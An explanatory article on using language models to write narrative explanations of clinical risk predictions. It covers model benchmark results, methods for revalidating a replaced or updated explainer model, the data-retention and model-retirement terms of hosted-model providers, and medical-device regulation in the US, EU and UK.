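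This arrangement also keeps patient records, attributions and predictions away from the provider of a hosted model. The provider still receives everything the user types, including earlier questions. A doctor who asks how a 78-year-old patient's risk would change if their blood pressure were 120 sends the provider an age and a blood pressure. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) describes an earlier version for energy data that could optionally send the provider summaries of the results.

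*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a compromise in which functions calculate the explanation and draw the charts, and the language model receives the results and writes a reply. The model can therefore warn users who draw conclusions that a chart doesn't support. It can also misstate the direction of an effect, but the user can check the reply against the correct chart.

### The same average, different mistakes

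Replacing the language model still matters in the Explainability Assistant, because a wrong function call displays the wrong explanation. Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 conversational turns. They counted a turn as fully correct if the model chose the right functions and details, or called no function when none was needed. The last three columns cover particular kinds of request, with the number of cases in brackets.

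| Model | All turns (343) | Conflicts with the conversation (15) | Relies on an earlier detail (38) | Lacks a necessary detail (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 MoE | 89.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 4 dense | 89.5% | 20.0% | 94.7% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.9% | 13.3% | 94.7% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.8% | 53.3% | 73.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 50.0% |
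| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 40.0% | 63.2% | 64.7% |

All six models nearly always returned text in the required format, so the software would have run with any of them. Barbu and colleagues excluded a seventh, Qwen 3.6 Flash, because it kept failing to follow the format in a trial of ten cases.

The two Gemma models differ by only one turn out of 343, but they make quite different mistakes. When a request conflicts with the conversation, the model should ask what the user means. The MoE version did this in 13 of 15 cases and the dense version in only three. But the MoE version was more likely to fail when the user relied on something said earlier, such as a patient's number. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, though the gap is large. Failing to use an earlier detail may only mean that the doctor has to answer another question, whereas a wrong guess about a conflicting request can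 show the doctor a misleading explanation.

The most dangerous error occurred when users did not say which patient they meant. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek sometimes filled in patient number 0 or 1 without mentioning it. The screen would then show an accurate explanation of another patient's prediction, and sign accuracy would be 100%. The interface lists the function calls, so an attentive user could notice the number. It would be safer for the program to take the patient's number from the record the doctor has open.

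Some models also responded to questions about treatment or prognosis by calling several explanation functions, none of which could answer them. When the language model should not call a function, the user depends entirely on the text it writes. A judge model rated this text at 0.94 out of 1 for Gemma 4 MoE and between 0.73 and 0.80 for the others.

### What five users made of it

Barbu and colleagues also compared the assistant with a conventional dashboard of charts and sliders. They recruited ten people with a background in healthcare but excluded five, mainly because their answers showed signs of AI use. For practical reasons, they ran the assistant on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest of the six models on conflicting requests.

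Four of the five participants correctly named the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction when they used the assistant, but with the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most to the predictive model overall. The assistant had shown only the explanation for that patient, while the dashboard showed it beside the explanation for the whole model. Participants typically rated the assistant two points higher out of five for ease of use and clarity, but they trusted the two tools equally. A group this small can reveal problems with a design but can't show how common they are.

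One participant, when asked to describe the predictive model, answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite". The prediction came from the decision tree; Gemini had only chosen which functions to run. Someone with this misunderstanding might judge the prediction by Gemini's reputation, or think that replacing Gemini would change a patient's diagnosis. Barbu and colleagues recommend that the interface clearly separate the two models.

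### What templates lose

A template for attributions can be a single sentence with gaps:

```
{feature} ({value}) {raised/lowered} the estimated risk
by {size} percentage points.
```

For the ward patient, a template would produce "Creatinine (2.1 mg/dL) raised the estimated risk by 9 percentage points", followed by three similar sentences. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same principle for predictions about text, inserting the most influential passages into fixed sentences. A programmer can still make a mistake in a template, but one correction fixes it for every patient. A template could also have correctly stated that the patient in *NEURON* was not receiving dobutamine.

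But template text is rigid. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* describes template explanations as controllable but often unnatural, and most list features without connecting them. A template cannot explain how the ward patient's raised creatinine and low blood pressure might be related unless a developer has written a rule for that combination. It also cannot adapt to an unexpected question. One participant in Barbu and colleagues' study asked for the single most important factor and got a ranked table.

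Other shortcomings are easier to fix. A participant who worked in primary care in Estonia pointed out that the tool showed cholesterol in mg/dL, but Estonian doctors use mmol/L. A developer can add the conversion once and test it, so that a language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic for every patient.

It is not clear how much readers would lose by switching from narratives to templates. Martens and colleagues found that people understood narratives better than SHAP charts, but they did not compare narratives with template sentences. Some of the benefit may come from reading sentences instead of a chart, and templates would keep that part. *NEURON*'s narratives scored higher than a plain text version of the SHAP values, but only in ratings by a judge model.

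## How to test a replacement or an updated model

Even the stricter designs leave some wording or choices to the language model. A hospital should therefore test a new explainer model before anyone relies on it, quite apart from any legal duty to revalidate the tool. The same applies to a new snapshot, host or compressed file. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Save a fixed set of cases, each with its complete prompt, including the attributions.
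2. Decide how much change is acceptable before running the new model.
3. Run the old and new models several times on every case.
4. Extract the features, values and directions from all the narratives with the same extractor and settings.
5. Compare the two models case by case, and have a clinician read the narratives that differ.
6. Store everything for the next test.

Saving the prompts keeps changes in the predictive model from affecting the comparison. If a provider hosts the old language model, the hospital should run it on these cases early, because the provider may retire it before a replacement is ready.

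### Choosing the cases

A random sample of recent patients shows how common errors will be in ordinary use, but it may contain few of the cases on which explainer models differ most. The hospital should add a group of difficult cases and score it separately. The mistakes that Van den Bulck and colleagues found suggest including cases where an attribution has a surprising direction, where values are missing or unknown, or where none of the top attributions support the decision.

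Missing values are easy to overlook. If doctors order a lactate test mainly when they are worried about a patient, a predictive model may treat "lactate: not measured" as a sign of lower risk. An explainer model could misreport this as "the normal lactate lowers the risk", even though no test was done.

Another way to find useful test cases is to pick those that the current model gets right on some runs and wrong on others. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small Llama model ten times on 12,032 exam questions with some randomness. On 5,604 of them, it was either right every time or wrong every time. Leaving these out nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two compressed versions gained or lost a correct answer. But a different model may fail on cases that the old one always gets right, so a hospital still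 needs the random sample.

### Several runs per case

*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single run can miss. Six language models each answered 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital three times. Two emergency doctors scored the 972 answers without knowing which model had written them. The models diagnosed patients and recommended treatment, which is a much more open-ended task than explaining attributions.

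Of the 324 combinations of case and model, 34 produced at least one dangerous recommendation, but only three did so in every one of their three runs. One patient appeared to have had a stroke but had a tear in the aorta, for which anti-clotting drugs can be fatal. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two models with the best average scores, each recommended such drugs in one run and reasoned correctly in the other two.

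If a model makes a particular error in a third of its runs, the chance of missing it is 67% with one run, 30% with three and 2% with ten. Extra runs are most useful for cases where an error would do the most harm, but they do not replace extra patients. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

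### Comparing case by case

Because both models explain the same cases, the hospital can compare them one direction at a time. Let $b$ be the number of directions that only the old model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the new one gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these differences is as likely to favour one model as the other, so

$$b\sim\text{Binomial}(b+c,\ \tfrac12)$$

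Suppose the old and new models differ in correctness on 12 directions, and the new one is wrong on 10 of them. If the models were equally accurate, the chance of a result at least this bad would be 1.9%. This is the one-sided version of McNemar's test that Kübler and colleagues recommend. It assumes that directions are independent, but errors within a narrative often occur together. One remedy is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole patients. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

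Some answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model at temperature zero, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With different hardware or serving software, 2.4% to 2.8% switched, although overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points. The hospital should therefore first compare the old model with itself to learn how much variation to expect. It should also swap two attributions in a few prompts and score the resulting narratives against the original values, to check that the test detects the errors.

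### Why a non-significant difference does not show equivalence

Suppose a hospital tests both models on explanations for 30 patients, with three attributions each. The old model gets 88 of the 90 directions right and the new one gets 85. If the results are treated as independent samples, the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.25), but this does not show that the models are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 2. A test of this size would miss a real fall from 98% to 94% about 70% of the time.

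To show that a new model is good enough, the hospital needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference it will treat as unimportant. The new model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the example above fails, because the data are compatible with a much larger fall. For accuracy, the hospital usually needs to rule out only a fall larger than the margin, since it would welcome an improvement.

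A difference can also be statistically significant but unimportant by this standard. *NOLLI* (2026) compared language models' scores on English and Korean puzzles and found significant differences for four models, all below 5 points and so within the study's margin of 10. That margin would be far too wide for the directions in a clinical explanation, so the margin needs to be justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the gaps that mattered in its data were 30 to 48 points, and repeated the analysis with margins of 3 and 7.

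Many developers don't set a margin before testing. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found none with a margin stated in advance. A margin for average accuracy is not enough either, because two models with similar averages can get different questions right. In the same paper, two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 percentage points in accuracy on maths problems, but 9.1% of the answers were right only in the first version and 8.5% only in the second. A hospital therefore also needs a limit on how many of the tool's statements change when the model is replaced or updated.

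The limits might look like this, although clinicians would have to set the actual values:

| Measure | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Sign accuracy | no more than 2 points below the old model |
| Directions that differ from the old model's | no more than 3 points above the old model's own variation between runs |
| Largest attribution reversed, or a treatment invented | none in 300 narratives |
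| Unsupported causes or advice | no more common than with the old model |

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in sign accuracy from 98% to 94%, with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding a fall of that size) and a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the two versions explained separate, independent samples, each would need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.98\times0.02+0.94\times0.06\bigr]}{(0.98-0.94)^2}\approx373$$

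statements about a feature's direction. With three features per narrative, that is about 125 narratives per version.

The hospital needs more statements if errors within a narrative are correlated. For narratives with three features, it has to multiply the result by $1+2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same narrative. A correlation of 0.3 would mean 597 statements, or 199 narratives.

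Testing both models on the same cases can lower the number of statements needed. Let $d$ be the share of directions that exactly one of the two models gets right. For paired cases, $d-0.04^2$ replaces the term in square brackets. If the new model repeats three quarters of the old one's errors, $d$ is 0.05 and the test needs only about 238 statements, or 80 narratives. If the two models never make the same error, $d$ is 0.08 and the test needs 385 statements, so pairing doesn't reduce the number. The figure of 238 is rather optimistic, because the result would depend on only about 12 differences between the models.

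Showing that accuracy has *not* fallen takes more cases. Singh's formula for a margin of $m$ is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

If both models have a sign accuracy of 98% and never get the same statement wrong, $d$ is 0.04, and a margin of 2 points requires 619 statements, or 207 narratives. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. Singh gives this formula for ruling out a difference in either direction with 80% power, but the resulting sample has only about 60% power to do that. It has 80% power if the hospital only needs to rule out a fall in accuracy. Ruling out both a rise and a fall with 80% power means replacing 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula, which raises the number to 857 statements.

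Detecting rare but dangerous errors requires the largest sample. If 300 patients' narratives contain none, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Requiring zero such errors will sometimes reject a good model, because a model that makes one in every 1,000 narratives has a 26% chance of making at least one in 300. The 300 narratives also contain 900 statements, which is enough for the accuracy margin unless errors are strongly correlated.

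Running both models three times on 300 patients would produce 1,800 narratives. This would cost less than €40 at the rate of about two cents per narrative that He and Martens paid for revisions with Claude. The clinicians' time for reading the narratives that differ will cost far more.

### Equal scores, different kinds of error

Liu and colleagues also examined whether models with similar averages make similar mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.89 out of 15 and DeepSeek R1 scored 13.80, which made them equivalent within a preset margin of 1.5 points. Both failed in 7.6% of the answers classified by type of risk.

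| Kind of case | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 6.1% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 28.8% |
| Misleading first findings | 9.7% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 26.4% |
| Harm caused by treatment | 6.1% | 6.1% | 15.2% | 18.2% |
| All | 7.6% | 7.6% | 12.3% | 25.7% |

The differences the paper stresses between Gemini's and DeepSeek's error profiles could easily be due to chance, since they amount to only two answers in each of the first two rows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are a clearer example of models with different error profiles. Their averages, 13.12 and 12.90, did not differ significantly, but GPT-5.1 was misled by the first findings nearly four times as often.

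Comparing only average scores can miss dangerous recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, GPT-5.1's average was equivalent to those of the two best models, within the same 1.5-point margin, but it gave 12 dangerous recommendations in 162 answers, compared with two for DeepSeek and three for Gemini. Its scores also varied most between runs. The study was small and used difficult cases from one hospital, and all six models date from 2025, so the rankings matter less than this limitation of averages.

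A hospital should count its explainer model's errors by type and set separate limits for those that could change a clinician's decision, such as saying that the most influential factor raised a patient's predicted risk when it lowered it.

### Keeping the extractor and judge fixed

If sign accuracy falls from 98% to 94% after an update to the explainer model, but the extractor's provider released a new version in the same month, either change could have caused the fall. Even a small change in scoring software can have a large effect. In one of Singh's experiments, a different rule for finding the final answer in a model's text raised measured accuracy on maths problems from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was the same.

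Judge models can change in even more confusing ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared how old and new versions of several judges scored the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The updated Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but still wrote a different, specific justification for each. A hospital using that judge to compare explainer models might have concluded that they were all equally good.

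To tell whether a change in scores comes from the scorer or the explainer model, a team can keep a set of old narratives that people have checked by hand and rescore them whenever the extractor or judge may have changed. Li (2026) explains in *Who Drifted* that because the archived texts cannot change, any change in their scores must come from the scorer. If the archived narratives' scores stay the same but new narratives for the same prompts score lower, the explainer model or its host is the likely cause.

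The archive has to be large enough to detect small changes. Li replaced one Gemini judge with another that was only slightly more lenient on most criteria. With 200 checked texts and frequent rescoring, Li's method detected the change in all 60 simulations on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 texts and less frequent rescoring, it detected the change in only four of 60 simulations on each dataset.

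Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 calls to a new judge before relying on it, and then responding according to what changed. If the judge no longer distinguishes good texts from bad, the user should reject it. If it ranks the texts differently, the user should rescore everything or keep the old judge. Adjusting the scale is enough only if all the scores have moved up or down together.

Extraction is less subjective than judging, so its errors are easier to find. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found six errors, only one of which concerned a direction. That is about one error per 300 directions, far too few to produce a 4-point fall, but this rate holds only for the version they tested. The hospital should also record replies that its software can't read. In an experiment on debates between judges, Yang, Hou and Yang (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the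 Measurement*, 2026) found large shifts in accuracy. They could not interpret these shifts because their program had counted unreadable first replies as votes for answer A without recording how many there were.

### Regular checks between full tests

A hosted model can change without notice, so the hospital also needs regular checks. Each test can raise a false alarm, so frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years, even if nothing changed. When Li simulated the common practice of testing again after every new score, 75% of the simulations without any change raised a false alarm. A hospital can use a stricter threshold for each test, such as 0.4% for twelve tests a year, or a method like Li's that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

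*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) proposes a short check inspired by the control samples that medical laboratories use to test their machines. The language model must choose which of two things would be harder if both were solid blocks of the same size. Ten of the things are real materials, from marshmallow to steel, and serve as *anchors* because their approximate order is known. The other five are "life", "kindness", "silence", "justice" and "death". A statistical model uses 190 such choices to place everything on a scale from 0 (marshmallow) to 100 (steel).

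Harada tested ChatGPT 5.4 through its ordinary website on 25 March 2026. The model gave the same answer for all 64 repeated pairs, and placed "kindness" at 14 and "death" at 87. Changing the language or style of the prompt made no difference, but changing the broader framing of the task reversed 3 of 36 choices. A locally run model, which the paper does not name, gave inconsistent answers for 6 of the 64 repeated pairs and rated polycarbonate harder than steel.

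The panel therefore detected a change of prompt and an unreliable model. It could not have detected drift, because Harada tested ChatGPT in only one session and never repeated the panel after an update. Nobody has shown that a change in the imagined hardness of "death" affects how a model talks to patients, and Harada presents the panel only as a trigger for a proper review. The scale may not be very stable either, since "silence" scored 50 instead of 21 in an earlier pilot.

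A more basic limitation of the panel for testing an explainer model is that it contains no attributions. A model could keep exactly the same hardness scale and still start reversing the direction of creatinine's attribution in its explanations. A hospital could use saved patient prompts as anchors instead, choosing perhaps 20 for which the current model has stated every direction correctly in ten runs. A reversed direction in one of these would be a good reason to repeat the full test.

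## Who controls a clinical tool that depends on a hosted model

Regular checks can reveal that a model update has changed the ward patient's narrative, but they can't restore the old model. If the explainer model runs on a provider's computers, the provider decides how long each version stays available, what it costs and how long prompts stay in its logs. The hospital's control comes from its contract, data and device law, and its own records. The terms of OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2026 give an idea of what a hospital can expect, though providers revise their terms often.

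### Patient data in prompts

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, requires a hospital to sign a *business associate agreement* with any company that handles identifiable patient information for it. OpenAI lets eligible customers accept a standard agreement for its API, the interface a hospital's software uses to send prompts. It offers none for ChatGPT Business, so a doctor who pastes a patient's results into a ChatGPT Business account does so without an agreement, even if one covers the hospital's own tool.

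OpenAI also warns that the agreement does not by itself make an application compliant. Both companies exclude some features from their agreements. A hospital that writes all its narratives overnight might use a batch service, which handles many requests together. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* includes this service, but Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* excludes it. Replacing GPT with Claude could therefore force the hospital to redesign its overnight process.

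| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | only if the customer opts in | only with the customer's permission |
| Standard storage of prompts and answers | up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse | deletion within 30 days |
| No storage | with approval, which OpenAI can withdraw for particular models | by arrangement, but generally not for the newest models |

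The first column comes from OpenAI's *Your data*, and the second from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*. Both companies make exceptions, for example when the law requires longer storage. One of OpenAI's main interfaces also stores answers for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off.

A better model can come with less favourable data terms. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models. To use them, a hospital with a standard zero-retention arrangement would have to give up zero retention for that work, or qualify for a newer arrangement that keeps the safety data in the customer's own storage. Anthropic advises customers with patient data to use its HIPAA arrangement and does not consider zero retention necessary on top of that.

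European hospitals also need to know where the data go. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using health data, a contract with the company that processes them, and safeguards if they leave the EU. OpenAI can store and process prompts within Europe for approved customers. It offers only local storage for the United Kingdom, so prompts may be processed elsewhere. It charges 10% extra for regional handling of models released since 5 March 2026.

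The simplest protection is to send less data. The ward patient's prompt contains no name, date or record number. HIPAA doesn't cover data without any of the 18 kinds of identifier listed in its "safe harbor" rule, provided the hospital doesn't know that the remaining data could identify the patient. The rule allows ages up to 89, so this prompt would probably qualify. Under the GDPR, the hospital must still treat the prompt as personal data because the hospital can link it back to the patient. Identifiers are much harder to remove from free text, such as the radiology reports in *SHIELD*, and a design that withholds patients' results from the language model avoids much of the problem.

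### Fixed versions and retirement dates

A dated snapshot protects a hospital from silent updates only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*. The table shows the notice the two companies gave for five models that appear in studies of explainer models or clinical reports.

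| Model | Date of version | Announcement | Shutdown | Notice | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 3 months | 30 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | almost 4 months | 12 months |
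| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 Sept 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |

OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 half the shutdown notice that its own policy specifies. One user complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". People who use the ChatGPT website get even less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep them in the API.

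Published evaluations of a hosted model lose their relevance when the provider retires it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge that Yeh and colleagues compared with clinicians, is no longer available. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini two weeks after OpenAI had announced their retirement. GPT-4.1 had a sign accuracy of 94% and GPT-4o mini 71%, yet OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both. If GPT-6 Luna is less accurate than GPT-4.1 at this task, the switch could make narratives worse at a hospital that used GPT-4.1 while improving them at one that used GPT-4o mini.

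Features around the model can disappear too. OpenAI plans to shut down its dashboard for running tests and its storage for customers' prompts on 30 November 2026. A hospital should therefore keep its prompts and test cases in its own files. Fine-tuned models shut down with the model they are based on. A hospital that has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose its version on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs on its self-service platform on 6 January.

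Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the latest version of its API, and requests that include it return an error. Older versions still accept the setting, but only at its default value for Claude 4.7 and later models. Van den Bulck and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of zero. A hospital that still uses that model can set the temperature to zero only through an older version of the API, and a hospital that uses a newer Anthropic model cannot set it to zero at all.

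Fixed versions have also become harder to recognise by name. Older names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, include a date, but the providers list GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 without one. A hospital should ask for written confirmation that the parameters behind such a name won't change, and ask whether the promise also covers filters and hidden instructions.

A hospital that buys a model through a cloud company also has to track that company's retirement dates. Amazon, for example, sets its own retirement schedule for Claude models. According to Intertwine Systems' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o installations from 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement date. Automatic upgrades keep the software running, but they are the wrong default for a hospital that has to test a model before using it. The hospital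 can turn them off where the cloud company allows it, have its software check OpenAI's model list daily for shutdown dates, and keep a second model tested and ready.

### Outages, prices and audits

If the provider's service fails, the safest response is to show the risk and the attributions without a narrative, or with fixed template sentences. Some software instead sends the request to another model automatically. Two patients on the same ward could then get explanations from different models, including one that nobody at the hospital has tested.

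Even if a hosted model's price rose tenfold, generating 100,000 short narratives would probably cost less than having clinicians test a replacement. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, paid $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat. At those prices, a narrative with a 500-token prompt and a 150-token answer costs about 0.3 cents, and 100,000 of them cost about $300. Models that reason at length before they answer cost more.

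A closed hosted model is harder to audit because a hospital cannot inspect its parameters, training data or filters. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which outside auditors examine a company's security controls. These audits provide useful evidence about data protection, but they don't test whether a narrative correctly says that creatinine raised or lowered a prediction.

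The EU's AI Act of 2024 helps a little. It requires makers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. It also requires the maker of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. Even with both, the hospital still audits the tool mainly by running its own test cases, without access to the model's internals.

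### Whether the explanation is part of a medical device

Medical device rules in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom have no separate category for software that explains predictions. How the rules apply to such software depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends the whole product to do and what the explanation contributes to it.

US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device since 2016. The current guidance from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA reissued it on 29 January, three weeks after the previous version, according to a transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and its recommendations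 must be for health professionals. The fourth condition, as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that professionals can "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and need not rely mainly on the software.

The heartbeat monitor by Khalid and colleagues would fail the condition on signals, and a tool that writes explanations for patients would fail the one on professionals. The ward tool is harder to classify. The 2026 guidance is more lenient than its predecessor. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because a tool gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The guidance also does not strictly rule out risk scores, according to Cooley's *Automation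 Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

Urgent predictions are different because a doctor in a hurry has little time to review the reasons for them. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes an FDA example in which software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours still counts as a device. A tool that predicts serious deterioration within 48 hours would probably count as one too.

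For less urgent tools, whether the exclusion applies may depend on the explanation. If the narrative is the only account of the reasons that a doctor sees, the doctor's independent review depends on it, and a plausible falsehood would make that review worthless. Replacing the explainer model could therefore weaken the case for leaving the whole tool unregulated. It is safer to display the attributions beside the narrative, along with information about how the developers built and validated the predictive model. The FDA also recommends disclosing that information, according to the law firm Frier Levitt.

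If the tool is a medical device, a narrative that helps the doctor interpret the risk is hard to separate from it. Even if the manufacturer argued that the text was a separate, non-medical function, it would still have to assess whether the text could affect the safety or effectiveness of the device function under the FDA's policy on products with several functions. Text that says a factor raised the predicted risk when it actually lowered it clearly could affect both.

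### Changing the model inside a device

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the US reach the market through an application called a 510(k). The manufacturer needs a new one if a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. That target is longer than the minimum of 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives before retiring a model, and the manufacturer also has to choose and test a replacement before applying.

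A *predetermined change control plan* is the FDA's solution to this kind of problem. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes later without a new application. The FDA's guidance, final since December 2024, asks for three parts. For an explainer model, they might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
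|---|---|
| Description of changes | replacement of the explainer model, with the predictive model, attributions and intended use unchanged |
| Protocol | fixed test cases, limits on reversed directions and invented treatments, and the steps for undoing a failed change |
| Impact assessment | the harm that a false reason, an omission or unsupported advice could do, and how the tests reduce it |

A plan that allowed "any newer language model" would probably be too vague, because the FDA expects specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A plan that allowed only models that pass a stated test would be easier to defend, but it is uncertain whether the FDA would accept it for a hosted model. Neither plan can cover an update that the manufacturer doesn't know about, so a manufacturer that relies on an undated hosted model would have to detect the change before it could follow its own protocol.

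In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent *notified body* has to assess it. EU guidance allows a product to combine medical and non-medical modules, but the manufacturer has to define the boundary between them. A narrative about why a patient's risk is high is harder to place outside the medical part than an invoice module, because it is shown to the doctor who is deciding on treatment. The manufacturer must have the notified body approve changes that could affect the device's safety or performance, and replacing the explainer model could easily be such a change.

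The AI Act classes AI in devices that need a notified body as high-risk and adds duties for it. Users must be able to interpret the system's output, and the instructions must cover any features that help to explain that output. If a manufacturer relies on narratives to meet these requirements, its compliance depends partly on the explainer model. A "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, requires a new assessment. Planning the model's replacement in advance therefore helps here too.

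These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed removing most of their direct effect on medical devices. Manufacturers have to check the amended text for the date that applies. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, regardless of changes to the AI Act. It exempts hospitals that build devices for their own use from some requirements if no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. These hospitals still have to document the device's design and review experience with it.

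The UK regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002, long before tools were designed around replaceable language models. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for predetermined change plans, but these are not legally binding. In its 2025 guidance on software that records consultations, NHS England considers products that summarise with generative AI likely to be medical devices, unlike those that only transcribe. Explaining a prediction involves interpreting patient data at least as much as summarising a consultation does.

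English hospitals must also follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, whether or not the software is a medical device. It requires them to keep a list of hazards and a written safety case, and to review both when the software changes. Replacing the explainer model should trigger a review even if the regulator doesn't require one.

### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person affected by a decision demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is sometimes cited, too broadly, as a general right to have an AI's decision explained.

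Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those that assess eligibility for public healthcare, set prices for health insurance or triage emergency patients. Medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient whose doctor relied on the ward tool would usually have no claim under Article 86 unless the tool also served one of the listed purposes. The article doesn't require attributions or a narrative, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

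The GDPR may give patients a right to an explanation, because it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a credit check, that a company must explain in an understandable way how it actually used the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. A fluent narrative written without attributions would not be enough either, because it would only be a guess at how the data was used. But the right has little effect when a doctor makes the decision and weighs the risk score against other evidence.

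### The case for a local model

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has a fixed copy of the model and keeps prompts inside the building. A manufacturer can submit that exact version to a regulator, and an investigator can run it again years later.

Early evidence suggested that running an open model locally need not reduce accuracy. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B listed the correct diagnosis in 70% of 70 difficult cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4. The difference could be due to chance, and both models are now obsolete. Buckley and colleagues concluded that hospitals might be able to run capable models locally without sacrificing privacy. But at the usual 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB, more than ten processors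 with 80 GB of memory each can hold.

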